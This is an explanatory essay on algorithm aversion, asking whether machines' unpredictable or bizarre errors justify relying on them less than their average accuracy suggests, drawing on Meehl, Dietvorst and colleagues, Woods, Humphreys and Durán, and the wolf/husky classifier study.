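# Unpredictable and Unfamiliar Machine Errors as a Reason to Rely Less on Algorithms

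## What it means to discount an algorithm, and how errors can differ

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a human judge to an algorithm that performs better, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. An algorithm here is any rule or program that turns information about a case into a forecast or advice, such as a short statistical formula or a large language model. The psychologists who named the tendency regarded it as a harmful bias. One defence of it is that machines and people make different kinds of errors. A machine that is right more often overall may still fail on cases that look easy, on unusual cases, after conditions change, or without any warning sign. If so, it may be reasonable to rely on the machine less than its overall accuracy would suggest.

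Suppose a small business owner asks two advisers the same hundred tax questions, and each gets ninety right. The cautious adviser misses the ten hardest questions and admits to being unsure about each of them. The scattershot adviser misses ten questions with nothing obvious in common. One is among the hardest, several are of middling difficulty, and a few are trivial, such as how many months there are in a quarter. This adviser gives all hundred answers in the same confident tone. Either adviser could be a person or a machine.

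### Reliance, accuracy and discounting

Reliance is how far a person's decision follows an adviser's output. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, distinguishes relying on another party, which means acting on its advice, from trusting it, which means accepting vulnerability to it. A person may distrust an adviser that makes erratic errors but still file its figures because the deadline is tonight. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured reliance by how much money participants bid to use an AI tool.

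Average accuracy is the share of cases an adviser gets right over a stated set of cases, so it can change a lot with the set. Over these hundred questions, the two advisers tie at 90%. If the ten hardest are removed because the owner's affairs are simple, the cautious adviser gets all ninety remaining questions right, while the scattershot adviser gets eighty-one, which is still 90%. On the ten hardest alone, the cautious adviser gets none right and the scattershot adviser gets nine.

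A good benchmark score can also mislead because of how it weights cases. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) illustrates this with a bridge that alternates between 2-metre spans and more dangerous 8-metre spans. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. A person walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who can tolerate an average of 6 metres would be right to stay off, even though the engineer's figure looks fine. In this analogy, the pylons are an AI system's knowledge and the planks between them are its guesses. Users spend more of their time over wide gaps than a count of the gaps would suggest.

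To discount a machine is to rely on it less than its average accuracy alone would suggest. The word carries no verdict, which is why it is more useful here than "under-reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines under-reliance as rejecting correct AI advice and over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. An owner who ignores the scattershot adviser on exactly the ten questions it gets wrong has discounted it, and has rejected no correct advice whatever. (The trouble, of course, is knowing which ten.)

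Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, find that the literature uses "algorithm aversion" for a preference for human judgment in three cases: when the algorithm does better, when nobody knows which does better, and when the human does better. In the third case the preference seems perfectly sound, and only the first is in dispute here. Sunstein and Gaffe write that aversion in the first case "appears to be" a serious mistake. They hedge because there might be a good reason to favour a human judge in the particular case. They also list motives that have little to do with the kind of errors a machine makes, including a wish to stay in control and moral discomfort at judgment by a machine. A person with those motives would reject an algorithm even if it made the same errors as a human.

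### The 2015 experiments

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) is the source of the term and the standard evidence for it. By then, decades of research had favoured formulas over expert judgment. One meta-analysis it cites, by Grove and colleagues, pooled 136 studies that predicted human health and behaviour, and found that algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. Dietvorst and colleagues wanted to know why people still chose human forecasters.

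In their first study, 361 participants played business-school admissions officers. Their task was to read the application data of real past students and forecast how well each had done, as a percentile of the class. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same kind of data. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made fifteen practice forecasts and saw how far off each was. Another saw fifteen of the model's forecasts with the true results. A third made forecasts and saw the model's alongside, and a control group skipped the practice. All participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The choice covered all ten students, so nobody could follow the model on some and overrule it on others.

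Four further studies varied the setting. One showed all 206 participants both forecasters and changed the payment rule. Two, with 410 and 1,036 participants, switched the task to ranking US states by number of departing airline passengers. In the last, 354 people chose between the model and another participant, so pride in their own forecasts could not affect the choice.

The model won in every study. Human forecasters produced 15–29% more error than the model on the students and 90–97% more on the airline passengers. Of the 741 people who saw both forecasters in practice, 610 saw the model come out ahead. And yet seeing the model at work made people less willing to bet on it. *Reproducing the original findings*, a recomputation from the original data, gives the raw counts for the largest study:

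| What participants saw before choosing | Chose the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 145 of 267 | 54% |
| Only their own forecasts | 157 of 261 | 60% |
| Only the model's forecasts | 111 of 253 | 44% |
| Both | 106 of 255 | 42% |

Most of the people in the bottom row had just watched a model make, on average, about half as much error as they did. The minority who beat the model do not account for the drop. When Dietvorst and colleagues kept only the participants who had seen the model win, the aversion remained in all four studies that allowed the comparison, although in one of them the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Seeing the model err lowered confidence in the model in all four studies, while seeing the human err lowered confidence in the human in only one, even though the human errors were larger.

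People bet on the worse forecaster and lost money by it, which is a strong form of discounting. It is less clear how much this bears on the defence, because the model's mistakes were not strange. It missed a student's percentile by about 23 points on average, while participants missed by about 27, so its errors were of the same kind as theirs and somewhat smaller. In the four studies that included the question, participants also rated the model better than the human at avoiding obvious mistakes. One result gives the defence some support. In the largest study, participants who had seen the model perform thought it more likely to make a "really bad estimate" than the others did (4.4 against 3.8 on a nine-point scale). The experiments therefore establish that people will discount a better forecaster even when its errors are ordinary, but not whether discounting is reasonable when the errors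 are peculiar.

People don't always discount algorithms. MIT's *How we really judge AI* discusses the 2015 paper alongside a well-known 2019 paper in which people preferred advice from an algorithm. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 experimental results on consumers and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The aversion varied a good deal with the domain and with what researchers called the machine.

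People began arguing that strange errors justify relying less on algorithms soon after the original paper appeared. In the forum thread *[Link] Algorithm aversion*, one commenter supposed that people and algorithms both have blind spots, but wrote, "We've been dealing with human blind spots for the entire history of civilization". The commenter thought algorithms' blind spots were frightening because they are new to us. Another commenter replied that if a machine's mistakes are obvious to anyone with common sense, a person can check for them, which ought to make the machine more attractive.

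### Four properties of an error pattern

That exchange depends on an adviser's error pattern, which includes the cases it gets wrong, how badly it gets them wrong, and any signs that accompany the errors. Average accuracy does not capture any of this. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of tests of AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. They point out that a success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random.

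Errors can differ in where they fall. The cautious adviser's errors lie at the edge of its knowledge, where most of us would expect them. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, a January 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders say that human errors cluster in this way, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get the next one wrong too. They thought the language models of the time scattered their errors, and might be as likely to slip on calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats. Such uneven performance is usually called jaggedness. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to models that match experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. Errors in odd places can still be predictable, however. Anthis and colleagues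 give the example of a calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and incapable of language. People use it without hesitation because they know its error boundary, the line between what it gets right and what it gets wrong.

Severity is a separate matter. A trivial question can carry a serious penalty, and a hard one may concern a few dollars. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) writes the risk from a system's violations of its constraints as

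risk ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation],

that is, the chance of a violation times how bad violations are on average. The same product works for wrong answers, and it can hide a lot. Say each of the cautious adviser's ten errors costs the owner $500, while nine of the scattershot adviser's cost $50 each and the tenth costs $4,550. For one question drawn at random, the expected loss is $50 with either adviser. But the worst outcome is $500 in one case and $4,550 in the other. Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety score out of their overall reliability score for this reason: an average would bury an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the rest.

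The cautious adviser also warns the owner which answers it is likely to get wrong. For such warnings to help, its confidence must be higher on the right answers than on the wrong ones, which Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. They score this separately from calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. If the scattershot adviser attaches "90% sure" to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, since it is right 90% of the time, but the owner still has no idea which ten answers to doubt. Across the 15 models the researchers tested, calibration improved noticeably in recent releases, but on one of the two sets of tasks discrimination did not.

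Last, errors may or may not recur on the same questions. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents each task five times and scored consistency by taking the success rate p on each task, computing (2p − 1)², and averaging over tasks. If the cautious adviser misses the same ten questions at every attempt, p is always 0 or 1 and the score is 1. If the scattershot adviser has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly at each attempt, the score is (0.8)² = 0.64. Average accuracy is 90% in both cases. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction, using "bias" for the systematic part of a model's error and "variance" for the rest. It is not obvious which is worse for the user. Users can learn where an adviser goes wrong only if its errors are consistent, but asking again will never expose those errors, whereas it may expose inconsistent ones. Errors can also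 change over a longer period, as when tax law changes in January and an adviser trained on last year's cases meets new ones. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a machine learned and was tested on and those it meets in use.

The two advisers combine these properties, but real judges may have some without the others. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is wrong every morning and gives no warning, yet people don't mind the error much once they know about it, because they can subtract it.

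### The question

Can a person reasonably rely less on the scattershot adviser than on the cautious one when both get ninety answers in a hundred right? Can she still do so if the scattershot adviser gets ninety-three? Her choice is reasonable if it makes sense given what she can know beforehand, whatever happens afterwards. Relying less on an adviser can mean following fewer of its answers, checking more of them, paying less for them, or leaving the decision to the other adviser. When the scores are equal, the question is only whether the pattern of errors can break the tie. The second case is harder, and closer to the choice that Dietvorst and colleagues gave their participants, because she would be giving up three right answers in every hundred to get a pattern of errors she prefers.

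There are four main views. One is that only the track record counts, so an adviser that gets ninety-three questions right out of a hundred deserves more reliance than one that gets ninety, however odd its seven mistakes look. Another is that rare, bizarre errors can undo a good record, so an adviser that miscounts the months in a quarter deserves less credit for the hard questions it got right. A third is that an adviser is worth less if nobody can tell in advance where it will make errors or catch them afterwards, whether or not the errors are odd. The fourth is that two advisers that miss different questions are worth more together than either is alone, so the owner should ask how to use both.

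## The view that only the track record counts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a forecast. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the case, often with colleagues. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule combines the facts, and a clerk can apply it. One study he reviewed followed 162 new students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk predicted each student's grades by putting their school rank and aptitude score into an equation. Five counsellors made predictions using the same two numbers, further test scores, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview. The clerk's forecasts correlated 0.45 with the men's grades and 0.70 with the women's, while the counsellors' correlated 0.35 and 0.69.

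Rufus Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's count of sixteen to twenty studies comparing clinicians' predictions with a formula's, depending on how strictly the studies are selected. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. Meehl was cautious about this result because nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, a return to crime, or recovery from psychosis. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the field again in 1989, when it had grown to nearly a hundred studies, and reached much the same result.

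Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, break down the 136 studies in the meta-analysis that Grove and colleagues published in full in 2000. The formula predicted better in 64 studies, the clinicians did in 8, and the other 64 were counted as ties. To count as better, one method had to lead by a gap about as large as 60% correct against 50%. The eight studies that favoured clinicians had no field or type of clinician in common. In most of the 136 studies the clinicians had more information than the formula, and in none did they have less. Because almost half the studies were ties, the evidence that formulas are seldom worse is stronger than the evidence that they are usually better. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because it generally costs less to use.

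### The argument

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude from this evidence that if algorithms forecast better than humans, people should choose the algorithms' forecasts. They leave out the steps in between, but these are easy to supply.

An error costs the same whether a person or a program makes it. A business owner who underpays her tax, for example, owes the same penalty either way. Average accuracy also already includes the strange errors. If the scattershot adviser gets ninety-three questions right out of a hundred, its confusion about the months in a quarter is one of the seven it got wrong, and marking it down again for being silly would count the same mistake twice. An owner who prefers the cautious adviser, which gets ninety right, is therefore accepting ten errors instead of seven. At $500 an error, her preference for more familiar mistakes costs her an extra $1,500 per hundred questions.

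The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2023), in *The Use of Algorithms in Society*, argues that algorithms improve accuracy because they reduce both bias and noise, which is inconsistency from one case to the next. The gain is modest. In the median study, formulas are right 73% of the time and clinicians 68%, according to figures that the blog Conversable Economist quotes from him. But he thinks someone who wants to make money or improve her health should still rely on the better decider. People forgive algorithms less readily than they forgive other people, and on whether this is rational he writes, "If people want to make the correct decision, it is not." He makes an exception for people who enjoy deciding, or who value the learning or responsibility it brings. That exception does little to justify relying less on algorithms because of their strange errors, since a person who worries about such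 errors is presumably worried about getting things wrong.

Grove and Meehl argue that averages matter even to someone who, like the owner, has only one question to ask. They give the example of a prisoner whose captor makes him play Russian roulette with one of two revolvers. The first has one live round and five empty chambers, and the second has five live rounds and one empty chamber. The prisoner will pull the trigger only once, but he still has good reason to choose the first gun.

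### The broken leg

Meehl also supplied the best-known exception to his own view. A sociologist has an equation that predicts who will go to the cinema, and it gives Professor X an 84% chance of going on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his femur a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Nobody would still accept the 84% estimate. The equation is badly wrong because its designers left out fractures as too rare to include, and its output gives no sign of the error. Grove and Meehl admit that many different facts, each of them rare, may together affect a sizable share of cases.

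Grove and Meehl use arithmetic to argue against letting experts overrule the formula whenever they think they have spotted such a case. When a forecast has only two possible outcomes and the expert and the formula disagree, exactly one of them is right. Where they agree, they score the same, so any gap in their totals must come from the disagreements. Suppose that the formula gets 73 cases right out of 100, the clinician gets 68, and they disagree on 25. Then the formula is right in 15 of the disagreements and the clinician in 10. A clinician who was right in most of the disagreements would have the higher total. Because this almost never happens, Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians see broken-leg cases where there are none.

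That is inferred from totals, which support it less than they seem to. In the 64 studies where the totals were about level, the clinicians must have been right in about half of the disagreements, which doesn't suggest that they see exceptions far too often. Grove and Meehl raise a more serious difficulty themselves. Many disagreements may arise because the clinician weights the ordinary facts poorly and inconsistently, rather than because he has noticed a special fact. Suppose that only five of the 25 disagreements are supposed broken legs, and that the clinician is right in four of those and in six of the other twenty. He still gets 68 cases right. If he gave up his exceptions and followed the formula in those five cases, he would drop to 65, but if he followed the formula everywhere except in those five, he would reach 76.

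Grove and Meehl therefore allow that the right advice might be to overrule the formula only occasionally, with a high threshold. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this. An older study, which Pollock also quotes from Meehl's book, looked at overruling more directly. Fourteen counsellors forecast the grades of 543 students, and when a counsellor knew the formula's forecast, his own tended to be less accurate than the formula's. The result was only borderline significant, and it covers all adjustments, including those not based on an exceptional fact.

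Some people do seem to be good at finding exceptions. Sunstein cites research on bail in which algorithms outperformed 90% of judges, but the top 10% outperformed the algorithms, apparently because they used information about the defendant that the algorithms lacked. This is a problem for the view that overruling an algorithm never helps, but it gives an individual judge little guidance unless she has some reason to think she is in the top 10%. Grove and Meehl make a similar point bluntly to clinicians who claim that the studies don't apply to them. If only one or two clinicians in a hundred beat the formula, they write, nothing except pride entitles a person to assume that he is one of them. A clinician would need his own track record to support that assumption.

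The professor's leg is such a clear case because both the injury and its effect are nearly certain. Anyone can see the cast, and everyone agrees about what a cast does to a trip to the cinema. A parole board that senses something special about a prisoner usually has neither kind of certainty. But some strange machine errors are as clear as the broken leg. An owner who reads that a quarter has four months can be just as sure that the answer is wrong, and under the track-record view she may correct it. Sunstein and Gaffe allow for such corrections when they hedge about particular cases. Under the track-record view, however, the error is no reason for her to rely on the adviser less for the other ninety-nine answers.

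### Woods on "robophobia"

In *Robophobia*, Andrew Keane Woods extends Meehl's complaint to law and public policy. The title is his term for a bias against machines that make decisions. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the governor shut the programme down. Crashes with human drivers killed 1,010 people on the state's roads that year, and he made no special announcement about them. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm that favoured men for engineering jobs and kept its human screeners, although Woods found nothing in the press coverage to suggest that the algorithm was worse than they were. In several studies, patients preferred a human provider even after hearing that the machine was more effective.

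Woods thinks that people in these cases fail to ask what the alternative is. Dietvorst similarly argues, in an article from the business school Chicago Booth, that people ask whether an algorithm will meet a performance target when they should ask whether it will do better than human judgment. If the target is high enough, the algorithm misses it and people choose human judgment, even though it is less accurate.

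Woods then goes through seven explanations of the distrust: fear of the unknown, opacity, loss of control, anxiety about jobs, disgust, gambling on a perfect decision, and overconfidence in human judgment. He thinks they explain the distrust but do not justify it, in several cases because humans have the same defect. Judges, for instance, often rule without giving reasons, and the reasons they do give may not be the real ones.

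None of the seven is that machines make errors in odd places or without warning. Woods uses "fear of the unknown" to mean fear of new inventions, such as the refrigerator and the tractor in their day. Gambling on a perfect decision comes closer, because some people reject algorithms on the grounds that their own case is unique. This is the broken leg again, and Woods answers that they are giving up a dependably decent decision for a small chance of a perfect one. He discusses Stanislav Petrov under loss of control. Petrov was the Soviet officer who in 1983 disbelieved a false automated report of an incoming American missile because he had "a funny feeling" in his gut. Woods regards the story as an anecdote, outweighed by all the decisions that automation has improved. This seems too quick. Many slightly better decisions may outweigh one bad hire, but it is much less clear that they outweigh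 a false alarm that could have started a nuclear war.

Woods's best reply to the worry about strange errors is about aviation. Pilots who opposed computer-controlled flight said it would introduce new risks, and Woods says they were right. Automation has made some pilots complacent, and pilots now understand their aircraft less well than earlier pilots did, which may have caused some of the largest recent accidents. But flying is safer than it has ever been, and he thinks it would be morally irresponsible to argue for giving that up. On this view, a new kind of crash is no worse than an old kind, and what matters is having fewer crashes.

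Woods does grant some reasons for wariness. Algorithms may add to the power of the companies that sell them, and people sometimes rely on machines too much. The reason he ranks highest concerns equality. If self-driving cars reduced deaths overall but increased them for one part of the population, he thinks that a society might reasonably refuse them, and he says outright that the analysis is not a tally of benefits minus costs. So for Woods, it can matter who suffers the errors as well as how many there are. He also accepts that a higher standard for machines might make sense where we lack information about how well they perform. (He is equally willing to lower the standard. Cars that drive 20% worse than people might deserve a place on the road, in his view, if wide use would soon make them many times better.)

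### Two assumptions

The argument works only if the average comes from the kind of cases that the user will face. Woods's own example of cars does not meet this condition. Tesla reported one "accident or crash-like event" for every 3.34 million miles driven with its semi-autonomous system on, while the national figure was one crash per 492,000 miles. Woods concludes that the system crashes about seven times less often than an ordinary car. But drivers used it mostly on highways, where crashes per mile are rarer anyway, so the two averages cover different kinds of driving, and a person who wants a car for short trips around town learns little from comparing them.

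Grove and Meehl consider a clinic whose staff doubt that a formula developed elsewhere will suit their own patients. They reply that if the formula is 20% more accurate than clinicians in other places and loses 10% in the move, it will probably still be more accurate. They add that the staff also trained elsewhere, so the same doubt applies to them, and that the clinic can check by having a clerk tally hits and misses over a few hundred cases. This is a good answer when the formula starts with a wide lead, but with the median figures of 73% for formulas and 68% for clinicians, a loss of ten points would put the formula five points behind. How much accuracy machines lose on unusual or changed cases is an empirical question that a long record on ordinary cases does not settle.

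It can also be hard to decide which cases count as similar. Grove and Meehl use the example of the chance that Meehl, then 75, would die within the year. The figure goes up when his damaged heart valve is considered, down with his daily five-mile walk, and up again with another heart condition. Each figure is correct for the group of people it describes. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 such groups, and most will contain too few people to give a stable figure. A machine likewise has a different track record for each way of sorting its cases. An owner with simple tax affairs should therefore choose the cautious adviser, who is perfect on simple questions, over one that gets 93% right across all kinds of questions. That choice is consistent with the view that only the track record counts.

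The argument also assumes that errors do the same harm on average, and get corrected equally often, whoever makes them. The same error does the same harm from either source, but two sources may make different errors. In a 1928 study of parole in Illinois, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted the factors for and against each prisoner and compared the result with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists' predictions of success were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 76% for the count, but their predictions of failure were right only 30% and 51% of the time, against 69%. A board that cared only about avoiding bad releases might have done better with the psychiatrists, while one that wanted to avoid holding people needlessly should have used the count.

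The psychiatrists also left a sizable fraction of the cases undecided. Grove excluded comparisons from the meta-analysis if the clinicians could reserve judgment while the formula had to answer every time. This is sensible for measuring accuracy, since anyone who skips the hard cases will look better on the rest. In practice, though, when an expert admits to being unsure, someone else can take a second look before anything goes wrong, and a score based on answers to every case doesn't count that benefit.

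## The view that rare, bizarre errors undo a good record

On the track-record view, when a tax adviser says that a quarter has four months, the mistake counts the same as any other. Many of us feel that it should count for more, because someone who says that is unlikely to know much about tax. In a 2020 talk on neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, the philosopher Paul Humphreys used a similar idea to argue against a theory called reliabilism.

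### Humphreys's serious errors

According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. A person can therefore be justified in trusting her eyes without knowing any optics. The theory suits algorithms because, as Humphreys had pointed out, no human can examine every step of a large computation. In *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, the philosopher Juan Durán (2025) quotes the version Humphreys had in mind, in which an instrument gives us a basis for knowing a fact if its output represents the fact accurately and comes from a process with a high proportion of accurate outputs.

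Humphreys objected that a high proportion is not enough, because there can be "statistically insignificant but serious errors", outrageous mistakes too rare to change the success rate much. Durán illustrates them with a program that identifies crime suspects by their faces. If it matches 9,999 faces correctly and then places an innocent person at the scene, its success rate falls from 100% to 99.99%. A forensic expert who is a reliabilist already accepted that this might occasionally happen, and has no reason to change her mind about the program. In Humphreys's view she must stop calling it reliable, because a serious enough error undermines the belief that a source "truly knows" what it is talking about. Durán thinks the problem becomes pressing when there is no DNA evidence to reveal the mistake and the case depends on the program's match.

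This view can be read as a point about stakes. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that the more harm a process's errors would do, the higher its success rate must be before we call it reliable. They borrow an example about a man who sees a long queue at his bank on Friday and decides to come back on Saturday, when he remembers it being open. We may be happy to say he knows the bank will be open if a missed deposit means a small fine, but he ought to check if it means disaster. Likewise, a 99.99% success rate may be high enough for sorting holiday photos but too low for a murder trial.

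But the stakes were just as high before the program accused an innocent person. If 99.99% is too low for a trial, then it was too low all along, and the expert should have asked for better evidence from the start. For one error to change her assessment, it has to tell her something that she didn't already know. (Even then, it would not follow that she should prefer a human witness, who may be wrong far more often.)

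### Durán's defence

Durán takes the challenge seriously. He proposes tracing each serious error back to the reasons people had for thinking the algorithm reliable, to see which of those reasons has failed.

Durán begins with three classes of error, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An algorithm may miscalculate, for instance by rounding badly. Its method may be wrong for the task. Or its surroundings may change, as when people start wearing masks in front of a face-recognition camera. He then lists three types of "reliability indicator", meaning grounds for confidence in an algorithm: technical performance, such as accuracy in tests; sound scientific practice, including whether the concepts built into the algorithm make sense; and scrutiny by a wider community, through trials, replication and debate. He says serious errors arise when an indicator is inadequate, incorrect or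 missing.

Before deciding which, the user should find out whether the error was random. Durán's test is to run the algorithm at least twice under similar conditions. If the error does not come back, she may put it down to bad luck and keep her good opinion of the algorithm. If it does come back, it is probably systematic, and what she should do depends on the indicator:

- **Suspend.** The face-recognition program earned its reputation on uncovered faces, so its indicators are inadequate for masked ones. The user should suspend her assessment until the masks come off or somebody adapts the program, much as she would stop trusting her eyesight in fog.
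- **Revise.** Two researchers claimed that a neural network could tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces with about 95% accuracy. That figure came almost entirely from matching facial traits between two sets of photos, with no theory of crime behind it. Durán regards test accuracy as the incorrect indicator here. Once a better one is available, such as agreement with social and psychological theories of crime, the user must adopt it, even if the algorithm then no longer looks reliable.
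- **Override.** NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, flagged a woman named Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Nobody had thought to check for this, so the indicator was missing. Durán would let the relevant community examine such a case and, if it still finds the system reliable, override the verdict that one error had undone it.

He concedes that these conditions probably don't cover every serious error and that, in principle, any error implies some unreliability. Nobody can rerun a rocket launch. He also admits that relying on a community to find missing indicators is a partial return to human judgment. He has no test for which errors count as serious, since Humphreys gave none, and he assumes that experts will recognise them. He objects to Humphreys that if we withdraw our confidence after a single serious error, we ask more of algorithms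 than any theory of knowledge can deliver.

The defence is weak where it relies on the rerun test. Many programs always give the same output for the same input, so almost any mistake will recur. If a clerk has filed one passport photo under the wrong name, a face-matching program will misidentify that person every time but may be right about everyone else. Repetition shows that an error has a stable cause, but the user also needs to know how many other cases share that cause. Durán writes that NarxCare was reliable for all cases except Kathryn's. This seems too generous, because NarxCare would presumably also flag other people whose pets take the same drugs.

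In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan (2024) say that expert approval and a history of successful use are good indicators of reliability where a field has settled standards for using an algorithm. Their broader worry is that machine learning often upsets those standards, as it has in criminal justice, where people still dispute how much weight a judge should give a risk score. A theory that relies on the standards may then presuppose what it was supposed to supply.

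### What a single error can show

Humphreys's challenge is strongest as a claim about evidence. A bizarre error may show that a machine does not work the way we supposed, and if so, its past success may not continue in new kinds of cases.

The standard illustration is a classifier for telling wolves from huskies. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained it on twenty photos chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On sixty further photos, it labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and a husky otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers built a bad classifier on purpose, to find out whether anyone would notice, though people often retell the example as an accident.

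Suppose a user has seen it get a thousand photos right, all of them wolves in snow or huskies on grass. She thinks there is a 10% chance that it looks at the snow instead of the animal. Both methods would get those thousand photos right, so the record gives her no reason to change the 10%. Then the classifier calls a husky in snow a wolf. A method that looks at the animal might make that mistake on one such photo in twenty, whereas a method that looks at snow makes it every time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the classifier is using snow is now

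(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.69.

One photo has raised her estimate from 10% to 69%, after a thousand successes had left it unchanged. This also answers the objection that marking a machine down for silly mistakes counts them twice. The husky still counts as one miss in the tally, but it is also evidence about the huskies in snow that the classifier has yet to see, and the tally contained no information about those.

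*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument more formally. An exam can test a person's understanding with only a few questions because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. A good exam includes questions that nobody with one of those misunderstandings could get right. The same exam is a valid test of a machine's understanding only if the machine misunderstands in the same ways. The researchers asked seven language models to define 32 concepts, such as a type of rhyme or a term from game theory, and 94% of the definitions were correct. But when a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed to produce an example of it about 40% of the time. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are probably out of date, but the argument about exams does not depend on them.

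Mancoridis and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same exam, however strange its misunderstandings are. So a business owner whose AI adviser miscounts the months in a quarter need not expect it to do worse on the kind of tax question it has always answered well. But she can no longer trust it with a new kind of question, such as one about a property abroad, on the grounds that anyone who knows this much tax law would know that too.

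An error suggests a general fault if the method the system is thought to use would hardly ever produce it and some other method would produce it regularly. A mistake on a blurred photo reveals little, since a sound method would make it too. Finding the cause helps a great deal. The Ariane 5 rocket, one of Durán's examples, broke up about 37 seconds into its flight because software reused from Ariane 4 tried to store the rocket's horizontal velocity in a format too small for the number. That single failure was enough to rule out the software for any flight that would reach such speeds, but not for the slower Ariane 4. If the cause is unknown, changing one thing about the case and trying again is a good substitute. Showing the classifier the same husky on grass would be far more informative than showing it the same photo twice.

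People seem ready to take odd errors as a sign of low ability, but they are not especially good at working out what the errors mean. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were right, and the two errors were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students still trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and only twelve mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the researchers showed them which parts of each image had led to the classifier's answers, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

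Similar faults also occur by accident. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, describe systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays that picked up on differences between datasets, probably in how patients were positioned. They say such shortcuts usually come to light only once a system starts to misclassify images, which is a good reason to pay attention to the first strange mistake. But a clean record doesn't rule out a shortcut. They also discuss a system that seemed to detect cancer from traces of microbes with 95% to 100% accuracy. A later study showed that the microbial signatures were not real, partly because the reference databases contained mislabelled human DNA.

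### The range problem

As with Meehl's chance of dying within the year, the figure for a machine's reliability depends on which cases we count. Grote and colleagues explain that if the test cases are a random sample from some population, and the builders never used them to design or train the machine, then its test score is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on the rest of that population. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the chance that the estimate misses the true accuracy by δ or more is at most 2e^(−2Nδ²), where N is the number of test cases. For 1,000 cases and a margin of five percentage points, the bound is about 1.3%. The guarantee does not extend to cases from any other population.

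The snow classifier is right practically every time on photos of wolves in snow and huskies on grass. It is right on 80% of the ten photos that the students saw, and practically always wrong on photos of wolves on grass and huskies in snow.

The range of cases used for testing can also change which of two programs looks better. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell posts in a newsgroup about Christianity from posts in one about atheism, and it got 94.0% of held-out posts right. On websites about the same two subjects it got only 57.3% right, little better than chance, because it had relied on clues like authors' names. A second version, trained without many of those clues, scored lower on the posts (88.6%) but higher on the websites (69.0%).

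The philosopher Stefan Buijsman argued in 2024 that we should judge reliability over a local range of cases. As Grote and colleagues summarise his view, a process only has to be reliable over cases similar to the one at hand, provided that the range is large enough that its success there isn't an accident. This seems right as far as it goes, but it depends heavily on what counts as similar. If the case at hand is a photo of a wolf in snow, the classifier is unreliable when we compare it with photos of other wolves, many of them on grass, but looks reliable when we compare it with other snowy photos, most of which happen to show wolves. To know which comparison matters, we need to know what the classifier responds to, and we often learn that only from its errors.

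If the range in which a system counts as reliable is drawn after its errors are known, it helps users only if they can tell beforehand which cases fall outside it. Durán describes an AI system that identified an arthritis drug, baricitinib, as a treatment for COVID-19. The drug worked, but it can make patients more vulnerable to other viruses, which is dangerous for those with weak immune systems. Durán says that the system remains reliable for everyone else. That may be fair, because doctors can usually tell beforehand which patients to exclude. Without that condition, any machine could be called reliable by excluding the cases where it fails. A stopped clock, for example, would count as reliable at the two moments a day when it is right, even though its users would need another clock to identify those moments.

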